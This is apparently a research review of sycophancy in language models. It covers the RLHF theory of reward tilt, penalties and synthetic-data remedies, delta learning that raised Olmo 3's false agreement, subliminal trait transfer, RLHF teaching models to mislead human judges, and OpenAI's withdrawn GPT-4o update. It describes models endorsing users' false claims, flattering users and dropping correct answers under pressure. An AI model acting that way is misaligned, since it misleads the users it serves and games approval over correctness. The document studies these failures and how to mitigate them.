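Shapira and colleagues work out when optimisation should raise agreement and when it should lower it. They start from the ideal RLHF solution, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β)/Z. Take a prompt on which the user is wrong, and let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. The agreement rate before training is the average of A over the reference model's answers. Afterwards it is the average of A × exp(r/β), divided by Z. Since Z is itself the average of exp(r/β), subtracting the old rate from the new one gives

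change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(r/β) than correcting ones. The same result is easier to use in terms of odds:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average over correcting answers)

When optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change in agreement is then approximately

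p × (1 − p) × tilt / β

where p is the agreement rate before training and the tilt is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. In this case only the sign of the tilt determines whether agreement rises or falls.

The theory then connects the tilt to the judges' preferences. Only mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, directly show whether judges prefer agreement to correction. If P is the probability that a judge prefers the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, the mixed-pair bias is the average of the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), over all such pairs. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt equals this bias if the judges fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity.

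Suppose judges comparing replies to the Sydney user prefer "Yes, it's Sydney" to the correction 60 per cent of the time, and consider all agreeing answers equally good and all corrections equally good. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 at β = 1, and by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, at β = 0.1. The table shows the resulting agreement rates for three starting points.

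| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 49% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 7.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

At β = 0.1, training raises the model's rate of agreement with this user from 30 to 96 per cent, although four in ten judgements went against agreement. The weak-optimisation formula predicts a rise of 8.5 points at β = 1, close to the true 9.1. At β = 0.1 it predicts a rise of 85 points, which is impossible because it would take the rate above 100 per cent.

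Even a 56 to 44 preference for agreement, about the size of the largest single effects that Sharma and colleagues found, would raise agreement from 30 to 83 per cent at β = 0.1 if nothing offset it.

### When a bias does not raise agreement

The effect nearly disappears when the model is already confident. The product p × (1 − p) is 0.21 for a model that agrees 30 per cent of the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates amplification. Under strong optimisation, this may hold only if the model is extremely confident, since the table shows a starting rate of 1 per cent still growing to 37 per cent at β = 0.1.

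The model also has to remain confident in the correct answer after the user gives an opinion. The models that Wei and colleagues tested on false sums were almost always right when the user gave no opinion, but they agreed with users who said the sums were correct. A developer who tests a model only with neutral questions could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe from this effect.

The tilt can be negative even when judges usually favour agreement, because the bias is an average of log-odds, not of votes. Suppose that agreeing answers beat nine-tenths of the corrections 60 per cent of the time, but beat the remaining tenth, which are very clear and well explained, only 1 per cent of the time. Judges still choose agreement in 54 per cent of mixed pairs. But the log-odds of agreement are +0.4 against the ordinary corrections and −4.6 against the excellent ones, so the weighted average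 is −0.09. At β = 1, training would shift probability towards the excellent corrections, and agreement would fall from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues prove the point with a different case, in which a few agreeing answers are terrible. These answers also make the average tilt negative, but stronger optimisation can still increase agreement, because training steers away from them and keeps the attractive ones. With the same numbers as above, agreement would rise to 37 per cent at β = 1. The average reward is therefore a reliable guide only to the effects of weak optimisation. The effects of strong optimisation depend mostly on whether the highest-scoring answers agree with or correct the user.

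Judges may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model, for example if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers construct a set of four answers for which the mixed-pair bias is positive (0.32) while the fitted reward slightly favours correction (−0.07). They also prove that a bias of 0.405 guarantees a positive tilt if all the relevant probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

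### Measuring the tilt

To see how common a positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used question-and-answer prompts from Sharma and colleagues' tests. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure, and in others the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, and 64 correcting answers by instructing it to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

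The average reward was higher for agreeing with the user than for correcting them on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Training with the same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy on some questions and increase it on others, which an average over all prompts could hide. This may be one reason why Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy rise while others fell.

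The researchers next divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to a different model's answers. As the theory predicts, increasing N raised agreement on prompts with a positive tilt and lowered it on those with a negative tilt. The same model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning with PPO than before it.

The best-of-N test is good evidence that a bias towards agreement measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. It is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from, since the same reward model both measured the bias and chose the answers. The instruction to support the user may also have produced warmer or more confident text, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may come from the reward model favouring encouraging text. Some prompts also do not clearly involve a false belief.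 In one of three examples that the paper picks at random to illustrate the scores, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### People who judge answers to their own prompts

The theory assumes that judges are biased towards agreement, and Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons for this bias. A judge may choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder or spares the user embarrassment, even if the judge knows that the user is wrong. Or the judge may share the user's misconception and choose the answer that sounds right.

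If shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital will tend to mark a correction as wrong, but most independent judges will not share that belief. The researchers therefore conjecture that models trained on prompt writers' ratings become more sycophantic than models trained on other people's ratings.

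Nobody has tested this conjecture in the work described here. A fair test would give both groups the same prompts and answers, then train a separate reward model on each group's labels. The crowd workers in the misconception experiment sometimes preferred the false reply even though they had not written the prompts, so using independent judges would not remove the bias completely. However, those workers had no access to reference sources and were reading falsehoods chosen because they were persuasive.

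### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the reward favours false agreement, the developer can subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that endorses the user's false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising on a given prompt:

penalty = β × ln(average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers / average over correcting answers)

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the worked example it is 0.405 at every β, and subtracting it removes the advantage of agreeing answers, so the model agrees 30 per cent of the time, as it did before training. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced among all policies that don't raise agreement. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so training can still favour clearer and better-written answers within each group.

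The correction keeps the rate of sycophancy from rising above the original 30 per cent, but doesn't reduce it. That is a serious limitation if, as Sharma and colleagues found, much of the sycophancy is present before reinforcement learning starts. A developer could lower the rate with a larger penalty, but the resulting policy would be further from the ordinary RLHF policy.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical at scale. The researchers derive a single penalty for a collection of prompts, which keeps average agreement from rising. Agreement can still rise on prompts with an unusually large tilt if it falls on others. The researchers did not train a model with either kind of penalty.

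Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar idea. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to score each answer for sycophancy. They then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. The probe was trained on about 400 examples and classified 94 per cent of test examples correctly.

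One test used feedback about poems. A model commented on each poem three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they liked it, and once after they said they disliked it. The model counted as more sycophantic the more its comments followed the user's stated opinion. When a reward model called UltraRM selected the best of up to 32 comments, sycophancy grew with the number of comments to choose from, but it fell when the penalised reward was used for the selection.

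With a second reward model, Starling-RM, selecting by the ordinary reward instead reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM's training data, which was entirely synthetic, may have contained less of the human bias, or that the model may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy. Either way, a reward learned from preferences need not favour sycophancy, which fits the theory's emphasis on the sign of the tilt. The experiment covered only best-of-N selection and measured whether feedback on poems changed in tone, so it doesn't show that the penalty would stop a model from endorsing false claims.

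### The need for a reliable detector

Applying an agreement penalty requires judging whether the user is wrong and whether the answer endorses the error. If the system judges a correct user to be wrong, the penalty discourages a true answer. At β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.405 divides the odds of agreeing by 58 unless a higher reward for the correct answer offsets it.

Papadatos and Freedman ran into this difficulty when they built their probe. When they trained it only on questions of opinion, it treated all agreement as sycophantic, so it would have penalised a model for agreeing that the earth is round. They added examples in which the user had misread the tone of a film review, and counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user and the model were both wrong. They also warn that earlier research found probes to be brittle, and that many application developers cannot access the internals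 of the reward models behind leading systems.

A reply can also endorse a false belief implicitly, by leaving out the evidence against it or by answering a loaded question without challenging the premise. Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector to make systematic errors, and training against the detector rewards the policy for exploiting them. A model might learn to stop writing "you're right" but still leave the user with the wrong idea.

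Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction that needs no separate detector. Before the reward model scored an answer, they added a short exchange in which the user asks for the truth and the assistant promises to provide it. Selecting answers with this modified reward model consistently produced less sycophancy than selecting with the original. On the misconceptions, though, it still performed much worse than a perfect selector. The added exchange may change which answers the reward model scores highly, but it can't add knowledge that is missing from the model.

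### Synthetic data that separates opinion from truth

Wei and colleagues changed the training examples, not the reward. They took labelled data from 17 public language datasets and turned each item into a true or false claim, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agrees or disagrees with the claim. The correct response depends only on the claim, so the user's opinion doesn't help predict it. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the 8-billion-parameter model.

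After this training, the models repeated the user's view on opinion questions 4.7 to 10 per cent less often. On the false sums, the larger models were almost always right even when the user said the sums were correct, although the new data contained no mathematics. The smallest model became worse and agreed with every false sum.

The method works only if the model already knows whether the claims are true. Otherwise, an example in which the right response contradicts the user looks to the model like an instruction to agree or disagree at random. The researchers therefore removed every claim that the model judged incorrectly when shown no user opinion. One of the 62-billion-parameter models was nearly perfect on the sums with this filtering but behaved erratically without it.

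The improvement may also be narrower than the averages suggest. According to Papadatos and Freedman, it came from the questions about language research, not those about politics or philosophy. All the sums in the main test were false, so a model that always answered "disagree" would have scored 100 per cent. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test agreement with correct sums. In preliminary trials, their models could not reliably recognise correct sums even without a user's opinion.

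This kind of data lowers the rate of agreement but does not change the reward, so agreement can grow again if a preference step with a positive tilt follows. In the worked example, a model whose agreement rate had fallen from 30 to 1 per cent would rise to 37 per cent at β = 0.1. The order of the training stages may therefore matter as much as the data, although Wei and colleagues did not study a later preference step.

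Most of these remedies also assume that a correct answer exists. But a user who asks whether they treated a friend fairly may want approval, and the reply can't be checked against a known answer. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes training models for such cases on the judgements of simulated stakeholders, aiming for models that endorse users' actions about as often as human respondents do.

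### Models that disagree too readily

A model can also score well on a sycophancy test by never changing its answers. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this side effect with two kinds of follow-up message. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer without evidence, and when it had answered incorrectly, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right answer.

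The researchers used DPO to train four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to resist unsupported pressure. They also trained versions on a mixture of pairs, some rewarding resistance and others rewarding a justified change of answer. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. "Yielding" is how often the model abandons a correct answer under pressure, and "updating" is how often it corrects a wrong answer when given evidence.

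| Test questions | Resistance only: yielding | Resistance only: updating | Mixed pairs: yielding | Mixed pairs: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On claim checking, training for resistance made the model yield less often but reduced its ability to learn from evidence by even more. Both measures improved on obscure facts, so this loss is not inevitable. Training on mixed pairs avoided most of the damage for this model, though it made the model yield more often on algebra. Qwen3-8B rarely yielded before training, and training for resistance made it yield more often on all four sets of questions.

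Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same components inside the models contributed to both unjustified and justified changes of answer, which may explain why suppressing one kind of change can suppress the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues, by contrast, could increase false agreement while leaving correct agreement almost unchanged. Both findings may be right, because the second set of experiments tested whether models endorse a user's claim, not whether they revise an earlier answer.

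Evidence from other training methods supports this. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered incorrectly, with the user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models trained only to be sceptical of users could reject these correct suggestions. Three models trained with the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model's reasoning, accepted between 65 and 80 per cent of them.

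A user's tentative suggestion is weaker evidence than a reference note, and it's unclear how far a model should trust it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often a model adopts a position endorsed by the user with how often it adopts the same position from a source described as reliable. In half of the questions, the model's initial answer is wrong and the user or the source supplies the correct one. A remedy that only makes the model less likely to change its answers would lower adoption from both, whereas a selective one would still let the model accept corrections from the reliable source.

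## Agreement learned from data with no flattery in it

Shapira and colleagues theorise that training increases false agreement when the reward favours it, and that the reward favours it because the judges did. Blank and colleagues found a large rise in sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 that is hard to explain this way. The preference data contained almost no visible sycophancy, and the half most responsible for the rise had no judge.

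### Strong answers paired with weak ones

The unjudged half of the data came from delta learning, in which a strong model writes every chosen answer and a weak model writes every rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the model being trained learns from the difference between the answers, so it can improve even when the chosen answers are no better than its own.

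The simplest experiment used bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it close to the original 5.9. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the paired answers and moved far past the number of headings in either.

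The method also works for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model paired with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model matched the average score of Tülu 3, whose recipe requires about $10,000 of judgements from GPT-4o. Ettinger and colleagues used delta learning for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 after finding that further imitation of Qwen3-32B made their model worse. Qwen3-32B's answers became useful again when paired with those of the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B.

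### The rise during DPO

Blank and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3 on 1,000 questions from MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. They used 11 user objections to correct answers, including "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Some appeal to an expert or a textbook, but none includes an argument or another answer option. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons, averaged over the 11 objections.

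The rate was 12.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6 per cent after DPO and 33.0 per cent after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so nearly all of the increase came from DPO. The team then trained separate models on the two main halves of the preference data. The pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised the rate to 21.1 per cent, while the delta-learning pairs raised it to 38.1 per cent (the paper's text gives 35).

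### Predicting the student from its teachers

The two models that wrote the delta-learning answers differ in sycophancy. Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6 per cent of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B abandoned 0.6 per cent. To test whether this difference affected the students, Blank and colleagues had nine models from three families write new answers to the same prompts, and trained 15 more students on different pairings. They predicted each student's sycophancy rate from the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen model's rate to the rejected model's. This accounted for 76 per cent of the variance between students.

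The table shows six of the pairings, with each teacher's own rate in brackets. All the students started at 12.5 per cent.

| Wrote the chosen answers | Wrote the rejected answers | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
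| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |

In the first row, the student became far more sycophantic than either teacher, much as the student in the headings experiment went beyond its examples. Swapping the labels on the same answers almost eliminated the sycophancy, but it also made the student a worse model overall. Its accuracy on the whole MMLU test fell from 56.3 to 39.3 per cent, partly because about a fifth of its replies contained no recognisable choice of option.

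The two middle rows don't fit the explanation. Preferring Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-4B nearly doubled the student's rate, although Qwen3-14B was the slightly less sycophantic teacher. Teacher size fits these rows better. In every Qwen and Llama pairing, the student's rate rose when the larger model wrote the chosen answers and fell when the smaller one did. The OLMo 2 rows fit the log-ratio better, because the smaller teacher was more sycophantic and preferring its answers raised the student's rate, though only by about five points.

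The high R² also depends heavily on Qwen3-0.6B. When recalculated from the rates in the paper, R² is 0.77 across all 16 pairings, including the original, but only about 0.2 across the ten that don't involve that model. The experiments establish that the choice of teachers can greatly change a student's sycophancy. They are weaker evidence that the teachers' own sycophancy is the cause, because that sycophancy usually accompanies a gap in general ability.

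### Other ways of training on contrasts

The effect also appears with objectives other than DPO. Blank and colleagues trained the same starting model on the full Olmo 3 preference data with six of them: KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, while ORPO and SimPO don't use a reference model. All six use both good and bad examples and produced sycophancy rates at or above DPO's, from 32.4 per cent for one version of APO to 44.5 per cent for the other. The highest figure is uncertain because that model gave no readable option in almost half of its replies to objections.

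Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21.3 per cent, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Imitating the stronger models explains part of DPO's rise, and the contrast with worse answers appears to account for the rest.

### How a relative signal can carry a trait

A short derivation shows why the contrast could matter. If model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is ln(C(y)/R(y)), where C(y) and R(y) are the probabilities that each model gives to answer y. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

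policy(y) = reference(y) × (C(y)/R(y))^(1/β) / Z

The ratio favours whatever C does more often than R, whether or not anyone wanted the student to learn it. If the formula held exactly for conversations in which a user objects, the two Qwen models' rates of giving in would multiply the student's odds of doing so by 26 at β = 1, raising its rate from 12.5 to 79 per cent. The actual rate was 38.1 per cent. An exact match would be surprising, because the training prompts hardly ever contain an objection, so the student has to generalise from how the two teachers differ on other requests.

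According to lecture notes from MIT, such generalisation might arise because weak correlations across many examples can add up to a behaviour that none of the examples shows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each pair pushes the model 0.01 units towards giving in, and also one unit towards or away from it at random, for reasons peculiar to that pair. Nobody could detect the small push in a single pair. Over 125,000 pairs, the small pushes add up to 1,250 units, while the random ones mostly cancel and typically leave about 350. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its theory of how traits pass between models, namely that a trait has the same sign in every update and the content specific to each task averages out.

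Attempts to filter the Olmo 3 data are consistent with this. Blank and colleagues computed the average difference in internal activity between the models before and after DPO, then removed the pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed most in that direction. Removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although in earlier work removing 30,000 by the same method had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63 per cent. With random subsets of the delta-learning data, sycophancy rose gradually, from 14.3 per cent with 10,000 pairs to 27.3 with 50,000 and 33.0 with 100,000.

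They also used logit-linear selection to look for pairs that might carry an especially strong signal. This method measures how much an instruction to the model, in this case to yield to social pressure, makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced at most three points more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones. The same method did work on Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset built without delta learning.

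A filter may fail just because it is poorly made, so a second team's results are useful. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found a better direction for sycophancy inside the model. Adding or subtracting it while the model ran varied the sycophancy rate from 0 to 90 per cent. But using it to remove 30,000 pairs from the training data reduced sycophancy only slightly, and the words that activated it most in the data looked much like those that activated a random direction.

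### A general taste for agreement

The data may reward agreement more generally, and the student may carry this over to cases where a user objects. To check, Blank and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, examine all 259,786 pairs without telling it which answers were chosen. Claude recorded whether the user's message took a position, whether that position was true, and how far each answer endorsed it.

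About 6 per cent of chosen answers agreed with the user, as did slightly more of the rejected ones. In 3,761 pairs, one answer endorsed a user's false position and the other did not, and the endorsing answer was chosen 10.6 per cent of the time. When the position was true, the agreeing answer was chosen 87.3 per cent of the time. The labels therefore favoured agreeing with users who were right and correcting those who were wrong. Users corrected the model on a fact in only 11 conversations, and in those both the chosen and rejected answers went along with the correction.

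This is a good reply to the claim that the pairs openly favour false agreement. In the terms of Shapira and colleagues, the labels lean strongly against it. Their mathematics can still apply, however. The student receives objections of this kind only after training, so the implied reward may favour giving in to them even though the training data favour correction.

A related possible explanation is that the chosen answers teach the student to comply with requests more readily, since a stronger model follows instructions better. Six of the 11 objections contain an order, such as "Correct yourself" or "Try again", and a model that obeys it has to change a correct answer. The audit could not detect this effect, because the judge was told not to count task instructions as positions. Wei and colleagues suspected that their instruction-tuned models similarly confused opinions with instructions.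 Matching the teachers for skill at following instructions while varying their sycophancy would help test this explanation.

### Tülu 3 and the role of the pairs

Two kinds of preference data changed the sycophancy rate of the same Tülu 3 starting model in opposite directions. Tülu 3's developers collected answers from many models, including the one in training, and had GPT-4o score them. DPO on pairs built from these scores lowered the rate from 11.4 to 7.0 per cent, and the final training stage lowered it to 5.3. Blank and colleagues then used the same starting model and prompts, but had Qwen3-32B write the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the rate from 11.4 to 27.0 per cent.

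Preference training therefore doesn't cause sycophancy by itself; the effect depends on how the preferred and rejected responses in the training pairs differ. Blank and colleagues call sycophancy "a feature of the method itself" when discussing how it grows with the amount of data, but their own Tülu 3 result is evidence against such a broad claim.

It is less clear what protected Tülu 3. Using a judge is not enough, since the judged half of the Olmo 3 data still raised sycophancy. Blank and colleagues suggest that drawing answers from many models makes an extreme gap between chosen and rejected answers less likely. They couldn't calculate the gap for Tülu 3, because its data don't record which model wrote each answer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports using the Tülu 3 recipe for the OLMo 2 models, two of which abandoned 27 and 46 per cent of their correct answers in the same test. Without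 figures for their earlier stages, it is unclear whether DPO was responsible.

### Objections that name a wrong answer

Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?" The results are quite different.

| Model | No option named (11 objections) | Wrong option named (6 objections) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 before DPO | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
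| Tülu 3 before DPO | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO on judged pairs | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO on delta-learning pairs | 27.0% | 59.7% |

Olmo 3 already gave in almost every time before DPO, so its rate had little room to rise. Tülu 3's rate could have risen, but delta learning made it give in less often to these objections. Blank and colleagues say the choice of objections doesn't affect their findings, which concern differences between models. But that choice does affect whether delta learning makes Tülu 3 give in more or less often.

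The main test may partly measure how readily a model picks a new answer when nobody suggests one. Qwen3-0.6B gave in to pressure only 0.6 per cent of the time on that test, but 59 per cent of the time when the user named an option. The test also forces the model to reply with a single letter, so it can't explain its answer or express doubt. The study used only questions that all 49 models answered correctly at first, which favours easy ones. The rates may be quite different for open-ended conversations or harder facts.

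### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a more extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy often named the one the first model had been told to love.

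Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights, a method called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. In one setting, a model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the opening instructions used in training, but in only 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent before training. Other researchers dispute the label "artifact". According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), one team that also saw the effect only with LoRA treats that restriction as a clue to the mechanism.

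As in subliminal learning, individual examples in the Olmo 3 data don't reveal the trait. However, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes transfer between a teacher and a student that start out identical, whereas the Qwen teachers and the Olmo student come from different families. The Olmo 3 data also consist of ordinary answers that differ visibly in quality, so their meaning could carry some of the trait. Blank and colleagues list LoRA only for a side experiment, so Nief and colleagues' objection doesn't seem to apply to the main result.

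A closer parallel is *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026), which introduced logit-linear selection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on pairs selected this way can pass on a trait, even to a different kind of model, and tests sycophancy among other traits. In those experiments, the experimenters pick the pairs to produce the trait, whereas the developers of Olmo 3 were only trying to make their model more capable.

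### Larger models and a remedy

Blank and colleagues trained only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues repeated the DPO step with models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and sycophancy rose in all three, though least in the largest.

They also tested a remedy that leaves the data unchanged. During DPO, they added a penalty whenever the model's preference for the chosen answer depended on its internal direction for sycophancy. This kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO at all three model sizes, and the models retained nearly all their gains on other tests. Filtering the data and penalising individual answers did little better than training more gently, which reduced sycophancy only by giving up some of the benefits of DPO. To use the new penalty, a developer must already know which trait to look for, and reading this training data would not have revealed it.

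## Approval by users and judges compared with correctness

The half of the Olmo 3 data that raised sycophancy more involved no judge. But most chatbots also learn from people's approval, and how much this misleads them probably depends on whether it comes from users, who rate answers to their own questions, or from paid annotators, who usually rate answers to other people's.

### Right, approved and rewarded

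Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish correctness, approval and training reward. Correctness is whether an answer is right, as established by careful people with no time limit or by a thorough set of tests. Approval is whether a particular judge, often in a hurry, accepts the answer. The training reward is the number that the training program uses, usually a reward model's score. For example, if a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation, the answer "Yes, it's Sydney" is incorrect but can still get the user's approval and a high reward.

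A short formula connects approval with correctness:

approval = accuracy × (approval rate of right answers) + (1 − accuracy) × (approval rate of wrong answers)

Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time, and a judge approves 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Overall approval is then 64 per cent. Training could raise approval to 76 per cent by making the model right 90 per cent of the time, or by leaving accuracy at 60 per cent and making the wrong answers so convincing that the judge approves 70 per cent of them. A developer who tracks only approval would see the same improvement in both cases. Wen and colleagues therefore measure the approval rate of wrong answers separately, and call it the false positive rate.

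### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of trouble with user approval is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI was then using in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

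OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes to the training separately and then combining the promising ones. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thinks this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

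Before launch, the new version of GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured it. It launched the model because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

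By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What caused the change

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly. In the first, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, published on 2 May, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

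An invented example shows how harmless-looking additions could do this. Suppose the primary reward is 0.3 higher for correcting a mistaken user than for agreeing, so its tilt is −0.3, and a signal based on user feedback has a tilt of +0.5. Before training, the model agrees with the user 30 per cent of the time, and β is 0.1. Assume also that all agreeing answers are equally good, as are all corrections.

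| Reward used in training | Combined tilt | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | −0.30 | 2% |
| 80% primary, 20% from one new signal | −0.14 | 10% |
| 60% primary, 20% from each of two new signals | +0.02 | 34% |

A developer who tested either new signal alone would still see training reduce agreement from 30 to 10 per cent, but training with both signals increases it. The real update is harder to analyse because it also involved memory and fresher data, which are not reward signals, and because OpenAI found only that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

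Neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the evidence doesn't establish that the thumbs signal was the main cause. It also doesn't test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, because nobody trained a matching version on independent ratings. The accounts give no figures for factual errors, so it is unknown whether the model endorsed more false claims or mainly became more flattering.

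The episode is better evidence of the limits of approval as a measurement. Users in the A/B test liked a model that OpenAI withdrew within days for being too agreeable, and the aggregate figures did not show the problem. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, and that it is adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

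According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin has said that developers deliberately used RLHF to make a model sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest descriptions of their personalities.

### How often models endorse what users did

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. This kind of agreement can seldom be checked against a correct answer. Their main finding was that the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Many readers will take this as a relative increase, so that if people endorsed 39 per cent of actions, the models would endorse about 58 per cent.

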